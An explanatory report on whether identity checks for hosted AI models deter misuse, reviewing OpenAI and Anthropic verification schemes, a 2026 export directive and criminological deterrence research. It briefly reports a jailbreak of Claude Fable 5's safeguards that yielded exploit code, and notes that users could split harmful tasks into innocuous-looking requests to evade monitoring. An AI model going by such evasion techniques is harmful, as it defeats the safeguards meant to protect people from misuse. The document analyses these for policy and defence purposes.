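# Does identity verification for access to AI models deter misuse?

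## Identity checks on AI models and how they might reduce misuse

Identity verification for access to AI models means checking that a person or organisation is who they claim to be before letting them use a model or some of its abilities. The usual evidence is an official document and a live photograph. Banking, insurance and health care have long required such checks for risky or valuable transactions, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. AI companies adopted them only recently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so in April 2025, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed about a year later.

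In banking, an identity check is the first step in a wider duty called know-your-customer, or KYC. A bank has to identify its customers, judge the risk each one poses, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. AI companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives the reasons for its checks as preventing abuse, enforcing the company's usage policies and complying with the law. Such abuse includes using a model to break into computers, run frauds or get help with a weapon. It is hard to establish whether the checks reduce abuse, because nobody appears to have published a count of AI misuse before and after a check was introduced. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from criminology, from other online services that began to demand identification, and from AI companies' own reports on the accounts they have banned.

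An identity check also requires someone who can refuse a user access. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers set during training, called parameters or weights. The provider of a hosted model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, keeps that file on its own computers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can therefore refuse a user, monitor what the user does and keep an access log, a record of which account made which request, when and from where. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. After the download, no company controls access to that copy, so no one can require an identity check. Everything below about checks concerns hosted models.

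### The steps of a check

To verify their identity with OpenAI or Anthropic, users must first show a camera an original, physical passport, driving licence or identity card. OpenAI does not accept photocopies, screenshots, scans or digital driving licences, according to its *API Organization Verification*, and neither does Anthropic. The document must have a portrait and be unexpired.

Next, the applicant takes a selfie on the spot, which is used to check that the passport belongs to them. In June 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* allowed applicants to use a webcam, but by November Anthropic asked for a phone. OpenAI asks for a selfie only in some cases.

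Software then compares the two faces by their measurements, which explains why SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) lists a "facial geometry template" among the data that Anthropic may collect. An outside firm, Persona Identities, does this work for Anthropic and keeps the images. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it makes no copies.

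At this point a bank would check the customer's name against sanctions lists, which name people and companies that governments forbid trade with. It is unclear how far AI companies do this. OpenAI mentions "compliance or risk screening" among its checks on businesses but doesn't name any list, and Anthropic doesn't describe such a step in its help page on identity.

Any of these steps can fail by accepting a forged document or rejecting an honest applicant. Even a perfect identity check can't show how a customer will later use the model, so KYC continues after the customer gains access, with monitoring that lets the company connect conduct to a verified name. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which is for security professionals, requires nearly all members to let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic reserves the right to restrict or withdraw access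 if it finds violations.

### Verifying a person, an organisation or a purpose

A document and a selfie identify one person, but verifying an organisation mostly involves paperwork. OpenAI may ask a business for its exact legal name, its address, a tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorised to do so. It may then compare these with public registers.

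The company learns from these checks that the business exists and that one person may act for it, but not who else will use the account. An analyst made this point to IT Brew (2025) when OpenAI introduced its scheme, which verified organisations but not their individual users. The same is true of part of Anthropic's programme. When a firm on Claude's Team plan gets the basic level of access, every user on the plan gets it too, although only the applicant and the firm have been verified.

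Purpose is the hardest of the three to verify, because no register records intentions. Companies infer it from an applicant's standing and past work. The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, and Anthropic asks for more proof at each. For Defense Access, which covers tasks such as analysing malicious software, applicants verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms; organisations also vouch for their own security controls. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, report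 or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic limits this tier to 75 users per organisation by default. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems. Its limit is 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

An applicant can prove its identity and still be refused access, because some of the grounds for refusal have little to do with identity. According to an October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the legal environment in which an organisation works, the chance that somebody will divert the model's abilities elsewhere, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

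### Who has to show identification

Based on the companies' descriptions of their practice, most people who use ChatGPT or Claude may never be asked to verify their identity. A company usually asks because the user wants something it withholds by default or because it has become suspicious of the user.

OpenAI's scheme of April 2025 was of the former sort. As described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), it required organisations to present a government-issued ID from a supported country before they could use advanced models and some other features on OpenAI's platform for developers. These customers reach the models through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Under the present rules an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and repeated attempts may lead to a block. Failure costs little otherwise,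 since an applicant who does not pass keeps whatever access he or she already had. OpenAI also asks ordinary users for identification now and then, to make sure that they are eligible for its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

Users must pass a more demanding check to join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users a model or abilities withheld from the general public. Its members get a model that refuses fewer requests about hacking and software flaws, which defenders need to ask about as much as attackers do. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak and offers a Blue and a Red level.

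Individual applicants for Daybreak must be at least 18. OpenAI considers their identity, risk, intended use and potential contribution to cybersecurity at large. Existing individual members also had until 1 October 2026 to add a hardware security key, a small physical device needed to sign in by that method; Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had given the date as 1 September. The key addresses a weakness in any one-off check, since a verified account is worth stealing or lending. Members who let their security settings lapse can lose access and then have to verify again. Organisations apply separately, through an intake form on which OpenAI asks who they are, who their contact person is and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI also binds them to legal terms.

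OpenAI has found at least one technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the individual accounts affected and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI has not said in its help pages how many accounts were affected or whether any had been used to cause harm.

Anthropic's identity checks on Claude date from April 2026, when TechRadar reported on the new help page. In Anthropic's broad wording, users might be asked to verify their identity when they try to reach "certain capabilities", as part of "routine platform integrity checks", or under other safety and compliance measures. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic published a new privacy policy with a section on verification data, as PPC Land reported. The policy took effect on 8 July and applies only to consumer accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans), according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy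 Policy*.

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman described the practice more narrowly than the policy's text does. According to SC Media, the requirement applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and it gives them a way to appeal. If so, the consumer check comes after suspicious behaviour, and people who are never flagged would have no reason to think about it. The check can also reveal new grounds for exclusion, because an identity document shows a birth date and a country. In June 2026, Anthropic listed use by under-18s and sign-up from an unsupported location among the reasons it might ban an account after verification.

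Less is on record about the other large providers. In April 2025 IT Brew noted that Microsoft let business customers set access permissions for the OpenAI models it hosts, and that Google offered administrators similar controls for its Gemini app. Such controls identify employees to their employer, but they don't verify new customers for the provider. By late 2026, customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal to get the cybersecurity tiers, so Anthropic vetted them rather than the cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic opened the programme there only to customers with a special exemption.

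### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to bar a class of people from using two AI models, but the provider could not tell which users belonged to that class.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners who do defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

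On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive, which Kahn (2026) traced to the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

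Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. It tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and two from OpenAI, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. On that evidence, barring foreigners from Fable would not have denied them this ability. Anthropic is an interested party, though it says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

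The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of US organisations, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put at more than a hundred companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post that the controls of 12 June "are withdrawn" (reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide. Anthropic said it had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks. Fox Business noted that it was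 not clear which of the changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The identity checks on Claude predated the directive. The help page was two months old when the directive arrived, and Anthropic had published the privacy policy four days before it. Those checks would not have solved the problem as they stood. Anthropic accepts a driving licence, which in most countries does not establish citizenship, and OpenAI accepts residence permits, which are issued to foreigners. An organisation's verification covers the applicant but not the staff. To obey an order of this kind without a general shutdown, a provider would need a record of every user's nationality before the order came. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* similarly advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality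 of users.

### Four ways a check could reduce misuse

The directive aimed to keep people out, which is one of four ways an identity check might reduce misuse. The four rest on different assumptions, and each can succeed or fail separately.

Deterrence means that a person chooses not to misuse a model, or misuses it less, for fear of the consequences. For example, a student considering breaking into the school's marks database may decide against it after showing the provider a driving licence, even though the provider has refused nothing. Forrester listed deterrence of hacking among the benefits it expected from Anthropic's checks, but this was an analyst's forecast, not a measurement. A check can deter people only if they know about it and believe it could get them into trouble.

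Denial means stopping misuse by refusing access, whether or not the applicant fears being caught. Suppose a gang of extortionists registers a company in March and applies in April for Anthropic's Red Team tier as a small testing firm. The application fails because the company has not been registered for a year. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* speculated that OpenAI had a similar motive when it began to verify organisations, which was to shut out malicious developers and those from hostile countries. Denial blocks only the restricted access, so the gang can still use whatever the provider offers to everyone.

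Identity checks can also make misuse easier to detect and bans harder to evade. Providers can detect misuse from an account's activity without knowing who owns it, but if they ban an unverified account, its owner may need only a new email address to return. If the owner has verified with a passport and the provider accepts each person only once, as OpenAI does for its verified features, returning requires another person's passport. Verified names also help providers see that several accounts are linked.

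Finally, attribution means establishing which person, organisation or state was behind an act. Suppose investigators recover malicious code and the provider matches it to a request in its access log. If the account is verified, the police can obtain a name through legal process, which Anthropic says it responds to where the law requires. The named person passed the identity check but may not have typed the request. Attribution comes after the harm, so it prevents misuse only indirectly, by allowing an arrest or making the next offender more cautious.

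If a provider records less misuse after introducing an identity check, the cause might be fear of being identified, but it might also be that some people were refused access or that bans became harder to evade. Misusers might also have moved to another tool, which criminologists call displacement.

### Four kinds of misuser

The effect of an identity check depends as much on who is being checked as on how the check works. People who might misuse a model differ in what they have to lose, how determined they are, and how easily they can get someone else's identity documents.

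Curious novices have little skill and no settled plan. They use accounts in their own names, often out of boredom or bravado, and have a school place, a job or a clean record to protect. Lone serious offenders also work without helpers and on small budgets, but they have decided beforehand what harm to do, such as stalking a former partner, defrauding strangers or preparing an attack. Some of them expect to be caught and do not much care.

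An organised criminal group has money, a division of labour and repeat business. It can buy stolen documents or accounts that other people have verified, and it can budget for replacing banned accounts. A state-backed team has a government's resources and usually works from a country that will not extradite its members. It may be able to obtain genuine documents in false names or set up front companies with real registrations.

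These groups overlap, since criminals sometimes work for governments and a novice can buy tools from a gang. A government can also order an honest company to hand over its access after the company has passed verification. Anthropic lists the risk that access "could be compelled" among the factors it considers before admitting an organisation. Checking a passport or selfie would not reveal this risk.

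## What deterrence theory predicts for an identity check

Deterrence theory treats an offence as a choice that people make less often when they expect worse consequences. It implies that a curious novice and a state-backed team will respond differently to the same request for a passport, because they expect different consequences.

The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay by the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On this account, some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation differs.

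### The decision to misuse a hosted model

Applied to AI, Becker's rule says that a person misuses a hosted model if

B − E − p × S > A

B is the benefit the person expects, and E is the effort. p is the probability of punishment, and S is the severity of that punishment, in the same units as B. A is the value of the best alternative, minus its effort and risks. The alternative might be an open-weight model, a different crime, a lawful activity or doing nothing, which has a value of zero.

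Punishment follows only if three things happen in turn. Somebody has to detect the misuse, connect it to a real person and then punish that person. So

p = detection × identification given detection × punishment given identification

An identity check mainly raises the probability of identification. It may help detection a little by linking accounts, but it doesn't oblige a prosecutor to bring a case. Because the probabilities of detection, identification and prosecution multiply, the value of a check depends on how likely detection and prosecution are. If a provider never detects misuse, knowing every customer's name adds nothing to the expected punishment.

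As an invented example, suppose a provider detects 20 per cent of misuse, 10 per cent of the people it identifies are punished, and the punishment has a severity of 100. Without an identity check, the provider can identify the person behind the account in 10 per cent of detected cases, so the expected punishment for misuse is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.2. With a check, it can identify the person in 60 per cent of detected cases, and the expected punishment rises to 1.2.

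| Person | Benefit minus effort | Best alternative | Value of misuse before the check | Value after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with a good alternative | 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Switches |
| Fraudster with a poor alternative | 5 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Stays |
| Novice with no alternative | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Gives up |

The check makes misuse six times as costly for everyone, but only the novice gives up. The fraudster with a good alternative switches to it, so the provider would record two fewer misusers even though only one person has stopped.

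Better detection would strengthen the check's effect. With identification at 60 per cent, the expected cost is six times the detection probability. The fraudster with a poor alternative leaves the hosted model once detection passes 50 per cent, because misuse there is then worth less than the alternative's value of 2. If this fraudster had no alternative, detection would have to exceed 83 per cent for doing nothing to be the better choice. No level of detection by this provider would make the fraudster with a good alternative give up fraud, since the alternative would still be worth 4.5.

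### What the evidence says about certainty and severity

In this calculation, a government deters misuse equally by raising certainty or by raising severity by the same factor. Multiplying the punishment by six, from 100 to 600, would have raised the expected punishment to the same 1.2 without any identity check. Becker showed that this equivalence holds only for risk-neutral people, who care about the average outcome and not about how much the possible outcomes vary. People who dislike risk respond more to severity than to certainty, and the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk.

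The proof compares two slopes. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and U the utility of money. A one per cent rise in the probability of punishment deters more than a one per cent rise in the punishment if

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average loss of utility per unit of punishment, and the right side is the loss from the last unit. The average is larger only if each additional unit hurts less than the one before, which is how economists define a preference for risk.

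Research mostly points against relying on rare but very harsh punishment, which could save a government money on policing if offenders were risk-neutral. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) calls the economic evidence on deterrence mixed, with considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful work, and far less that it responds to harsher sentences. The finding about work suggests that a provider might also reduce misuse by giving novices a lawful way to practise hacking, because they would then have a better alternative to misuse.

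Nagin's view of severity rests on five studies. In one, researchers compared Californians with two convictions for "strike" offences, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower in the group facing the long sentence, but the researchers judged that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crime it prevented. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, added that the people convicted of lesser offences may simply have had better lawyers.

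Three of the other studies found no clear deterrent effect. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun cases against people with criminal records to federal courts, which imposed much longer sentences, but this did not appear to reduce homicides. In Florida, researchers looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when offenders move to the harsher adult courts, and found almost none. In a national survey, young men's estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority, but there was no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour.

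The last study was a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid fines. An imminent threat of jail was a strong incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short. Nagin concludes that the consequence has to be unpleasant but needn't be severe.

The case for certainty comes mainly from studies of the police. Durlauf and Nagin report that 10 per cent more police presence typically reduces crime by about 3 per cent. One study used terrorism alerts in Washington, DC, which brought extra officers onto the streets for reasons unrelated to local crime. Crime fell during the alerts, although Durlauf and Nagin caution that some offenders may only have waited for them to end. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled patrols at some of the addresses and junctions with the most crime. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent compared with similar places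 that did not get the extra patrols.

These results apply only partly to identity checks. Nagin thinks that police deter mostly by being visible before a crime, for example in a patrol car parked outside a shop, and that better investigation afterwards probably adds little to the risk of arrest. A name in an access log helps with investigation. The identity check could also act as a visible warning if users remember giving their names, but that depends on how people respond to warnings online. Visibility also matters more for some crimes than others. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Much AI misuse is closer to fraud than to robbery, since police patrols were never there to prevent it.

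The last step is from identification to punishment. According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, there is no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. Durlauf and Nagin note that few researchers have studied the question, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that this step is unimportant.

### A closer comparison: the Danish DNA register

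A DNA register resembles an identity check more closely than a patrol does, because it helps investigators identify who committed an act they already know about. In 2005 Denmark allowed police to take DNA from anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months. Between May and October, the share of charged people whose DNA went on the register rose from 4 per cent to almost 40 per cent. Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged before and after the change in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, using 66,911 charges against adults aged 18 to 30. They left out the summer of 2005, when police were slow to apply the new rules.

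Registration reduced the probability of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent. That figure mixes two effects, because registered people may commit fewer crimes but are easier to convict when they do. To separate them, Anker and colleagues looked at charges that police brought within three weeks of an offence. A DNA match usually took longer, so a fall in these charges had to come from deterrence. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the probability of detection reduced crime by about 2.7 per cent over three years.

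An earlier American study shows how misleading the mixed figure can be. Doleac (2012) found that violent offenders with a DNA profile were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders without one, apparently because better identification outweighed deterrence. Similarly, an AI provider's bans and reports to the police might rise after it introduced an identity check even if misuse had fallen.

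The Danish result is the best reason to expect identification by itself to deter some people, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI access. Everyone in the study had already faced a criminal charge, and a match could lead to a trial in the country where they lived. The estimate of 2.7 per cent also describes small changes in the probability of detection, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting the effect of a sixfold jump like the one in the example above.

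### Speed of punishment

Researchers know less about the speed of punishment. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious, pointing out that speed is hard to measure and that its effect is unclear even in theory. People always benefit from putting off a fine, but someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

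A provider can ban an account much faster than a court can try its owner. If the speed of punishment matters, a ban might deter misuse more than you would expect from so mild a penalty, especially if the identity check stops the person from opening another account.

### Why certainty might matter more

Becker's explanation for why the probability of punishment deters more than its severity was that offenders enjoy risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. He cited two analyses of seven serious crimes across American states, in which probability usually had the larger effect. Nagin considers studies from that period unreliable because punishment can affect crime, but high crime can also change how courts punish. Durlauf and Nagin looked instead for explanations that don't assume offenders enjoy risk.

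One reason longer sentences deter less than more certain punishment is that people discount the future. A longer sentence adds years that are far off, and an impatient offender hardly cares about them. Suppose someone gives each year in prison 80 per cent of the weight of the year before. Extending a sentence from 10 years to 20 then makes it feel only about 11 per cent worse, whereas doubling the probability of punishment doubles the expected punishment. Impulsive people may give even less thought to what happens later. NIJ's simpler explanation is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes and so can't respond when a legislature changes them.

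Shame and the loss of a job are also costs. Nagin calls these informal costs and suggests that they depend more on getting caught than on the length of the sentence. They matter a great deal for identity checks, because a person can suffer them without going to court. In the invented example, if a student who is identified would face an informal cost of 10 in trouble with parents and school, the check raises the expected informal cost from 0.2 to 1.2. That increase is as large as the increase in the expected cost of a legal punishment ten times as severe. But informal costs depend on other people finding out, so a provider that bans the student and keeps the name to itself imposes almost none of them.

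Durlauf and Nagin were less sure in 2009 that stigma could explain why certainty matters more, partly because a punishment may carry less shame once many people have experienced it.

In experiments, many people also overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so a change close to zero or to certainty feels bigger than it is. If would-be misusers think this way, even a check that raises the probability of punishment from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, as in the example, could have a noticeable effect. Durlauf and Nagin knew of no research on whether people about to commit a crime make this error.

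By contrast, Tyler reports a suggestion by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that perceived risk has little or no influence below a threshold of around 30 per cent. In the example, the chance that the provider both detects and identifies a misuser rises only from 2 to 12 per cent, and detection would have to reach 50 per cent for that chance to reach 30. Perceived risk is often higher than the true risk, but if Paternoster is right, most of the benefit of a check depends on better monitoring or on users who greatly overestimate the risk. The evidence doesn't settle whether he is right.

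### How people judge the risk

A check can deter only by changing what people believe about the risk of being caught. According to Durlauf and Nagin, the perceived risk often differs greatly from the true one, and most people overestimate it. That could limit the effect of a new check. Showing a driving licence might worry a user who wrongly thought he was anonymous, but it won't add much worry for one who already assumed that the provider could trace him through his bank card.

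Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, finds that people know legal punishments imperfectly but are sensitive to changes in enforcement, particularly for behaviour relevant to them. *On the Measurement of Subjective Apprehension Risk* (2022) reports that the numbers people give for risk are unlikely to be precise or durable, and that many people seem to prefer words to numbers when they think about it. Barnum, Pogarsky and Nagin (2021), in *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence*, point out that studies linking the real risk of arrest to crime usually assume, without testing it, that perceptions connect the two.

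Experience then changes the estimate. *Proactive Criminal Thinking and Restrictive Deterrence*, a study of drug dealers, explains that arrest tends to raise it and escaping arrest tends to lower it. Durlauf and Nagin describe the process as a crude form of Bayesian updating, in which people shift their belief towards the explanation that better fits their experience.

This can weaken a check quickly. Suppose a user thinks a provider is equally likely to catch 50 per cent of bad requests or only 5 per cent, so the user's initial estimate of the risk is 27.5 per cent. After five bad requests with no consequences, a user who applies Bayes' rule would lower that estimate to about 7 per cent. The new estimate may be wrong, since a provider can record a request and act on it weeks later. A provider that investigates quietly may therefore lead users to believe that it isn't monitoring them.

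Publicity can temporarily raise perceived risk. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drink-driving that reduced offences until drivers realised they were still unlikely to be caught, and offending then returned to its earlier level. Announcing an identity check could have the same short-lived effect if users never hear of anyone being penalised for misuse.

### Which offenders respond least

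The Danish study found larger effects among first-time offenders than among people with earlier charges, and no statistically significant effect in its older group, aged 24 to 30. The first result is encouraging for checks aimed at curious novices, although the Danish first-timers, unlike most novices, had already had one encounter with the police.

The study of drug dealers cites earlier work in which less experienced offenders gave more weight to their most recent encounter with the law, while experienced ones were better at recognizing small signs of danger. Fear can also make offenders more careful without making them stop. A review of research on drug crime, *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, found that perceived risk motivated some offenders to invent new methods. Dealers on streets with cameras, for example, learned to move so that the cameras didn't capture their faces. A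 criminal group might respond to an identity check by using another person's account, which would bring the probability of identification back down.

People with more to lose seem easier to deter. In the 1980s, an experiment in Minneapolis found that arresting men for domestic violence reduced repeat offences. Researchers repeated the experiment in five other cities and found a deterrent effect in two. One analysis of the later experiments suggested that arrest deterred people of higher social status but made those of lower status more violent. Students and employees who use a model under their own names have the kind of social standing that an arrest would threaten.

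Deterrence also depends on motive. Tyler concludes that it works for crimes committed for money, such as burglary, but not for expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. He thinks it is a poor way to stop terrorism because terrorists don't usually act by weighing what they stand to gain and lose, though he concedes that there is little research on this. Lone serious offenders can have either kind of motive. A passport check might make a solitary fraudster reconsider, but someone who expects to die in the attack they are preparing would have little reason to reconsider.

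Even where deterrence works, the effect is often small. In one study that Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. He argues that people's belief in an authority's legitimacy has more influence on whether they obey it, and that threats can weaken that belief. He thinks fair procedures may prevent this. For a provider, that would mean explaining why it wants an identity document and giving people it rejects a real chance to appeal. Evidence from the workplace is closer to computing. *Good News and Bad News About Incentives*, which concerns breaches of US medical-privacy rules, cites a study in which employees' intention to follow security policies was related to the perceived certainty of detection but not to the severity of the penalty. It adds that other findings contradict each other.

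### Offenders beyond the reach of the courts

One objection is that the most capable misusers face almost no punishment. A state-backed team safe from extradition is very unlikely to be punished even if it is identified. If the probability of punishment after identification is 0.1 per cent in the example, the check raises the expected penalty for misuse from 0.002 to 0.012, which makes no practical difference when the net benefit is 5. Nagin's reading of the trial on unpaid fines, that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows, supports the objection.

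The objection is weaker if being identified itself harms the team. A state-backed team may lose accounts it has spent months preparing, or its victims may learn who attacked them. Suppose that exposure means a loss of 3 for the team. The check would raise the expected loss from 0.06 to 0.36. That is still small next to a benefit of 5, but if the team has an alternative of nearly equal value, it could lead the team to switch to that alternative rather than stop. If the team passes the check with someone else's passport, the provider identifies the wrong person and this loss largely disappears.

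The prediction is less clear for foreign criminals without state protection. Their risk of punishment is low but not zero, because they may travel to a country that will arrest them, or their own government may prosecute them. Some members of state-backed teams may also hope to study or work abroad and would prefer to keep their names out of an access log. Nagin's review includes no study of such people, and the offenders in the research he relies on mostly lived where the courts could punish them.

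## Experiments with warnings and visible monitoring

People who break into computers remotely are often anonymous and abroad, so they should be hard to deter. Criminologists have let such intruders into decoy computers, warned some of them that they were being watched, and recorded what they did next. None of these trials involved an AI model, but they tested whether people behave differently once they learn that they may be traceable.

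### Warning banners on decoy computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reported two experiments on computers set up only to be attacked. Each computer rejected every password until an intruder had made a certain number of guesses, then let the intruder in. Some of the computers then displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties, that the owner monitored the system, and that evidence might go to the police.

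Intruders broke into 86 decoys in one experiment and 502 in the other. Those who saw a warning banner were no more likely to leave at once and came back just as often, but their visits were shorter. In a later trial by Stockman and colleagues, the average visit lasted about 15 seconds with a banner and 23 seconds without one.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register that grades crime-prevention programmes, rates warning banners as ineffective. The rating is based on Maimon's smaller experiment and two other trials. One of these trials, *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015), randomly divided 660 decoy computers into four groups, which had a surveillance banner, surveillance software, both or neither. Overall, the banner did not change whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit or whether they returned.

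Wilson and colleagues found that the banner reduced commands during longer first visits, which they called modest support for deterrence. This result needs caution because a banner can affect how long an intruder stays. Intruders who stay despite a warning may differ from those who stay without one, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison between the two groups.

In the other trial, Testa and colleagues looked at whether intruders moved through a computer's folders or changed the permissions on its files. According to CrimeSolutions, the banner had no significant effect on either. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, notes that it failed in particular to deter intruders with administrator privileges, who accounted for 415 of 553 recorded intrusions. Testa's trial and Maimon's larger experiment both used 502 decoys on 300 internet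 addresses over six months, so the two may not be independent.

The wording of warnings made little difference to intruders on a Chinese university network. In *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages*, Howell, Maimon and colleagues (2017) compared a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat with no warning. They studied 478 attacks and recorded how early each intruder checked the state of the computer, for example to see who else was logged in. They expected intruders who feared detection to check sooner. Of 36 comparisons with the unwarned group, one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. Howell and colleagues suggest that some intruders could not read the language of the warning.

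Many of the intruders may have been automated scripts, although Maimon described them in 2014 as "people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer" (Roberts, 2014, *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion*). Other researchers later repeated the experiment for a year on the same university network and found that scripts had produced most of the sessions and that the warning had no deterrent effect. In another year-long experiment, they made intruders solve a puzzle designed to block software before showing them any message, and very few turned out to be human. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) also mentions this criticism of the banner trials.

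Automation would limit the effect of a warning on an AI service in the same way. A program can send thousands of requests through an API without its owner looking at the replies. The provider would have to warn the owner elsewhere, such as at sign-up or in an email.

### Signs that somebody is watching

Maimon's lecture slides, *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, describe an experiment with the same four conditions as Wilson's trial. It tested whether intruders tried to erase their tracks, for example by deleting the record of their commands. They did so on 57 per cent of decoys with neither a banner nor surveillance software, and on 78 per cent with both. Maimon describes erasure as 2.67 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of decoys on which intruders tried to erase their tracks rose by only about a third. A banner by itself made no significant difference.

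Users of a hosted model could adapt to monitoring, like the drug dealers who learned to keep their faces away from street cameras. They can't delete the provider's access log, but a cautious user could split a harmful task into requests that look harmless. The provider's records would then make a warning look more effective than it was.

Maimon also tested whether intruders avoid computers that other people seem to be using. Decoys averaged 18.5 intrusions when nobody else was logged in and 23.8 when one ordinary user appeared to be present. The average was only 4.3 when an administrator appeared to be present, and 4.4 with an administrator and nine ordinary users.

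If the difference is real, the apparent presence of someone who could intervene reduced intrusions by about three-quarters, far more than any written threat did. But Maimon's slides give no margin of error for these averages, and some scripts may exit when they detect an administrator. The nearest equivalent on an AI service might be a message from a human reviewer about a particular request, which no trial has tested.

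### A warning before the act

Prichard and colleagues warned people who were still trying to enter a decoy website that seemed to offer "barely legal" pornography, whereas intruders see a banner only after they have broken in. Banners with a deterrent message halved visits, according to the *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021) from NSCR, a Dutch institute for crime research.

These visitors had put in almost no effort and would lose nothing by leaving, much like a novice about to type a first harmful request. But a decoy site records only its own visitors, so it can't show whether those who left gave up or found another site with no warning.

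### Police adverts against attacks for hire

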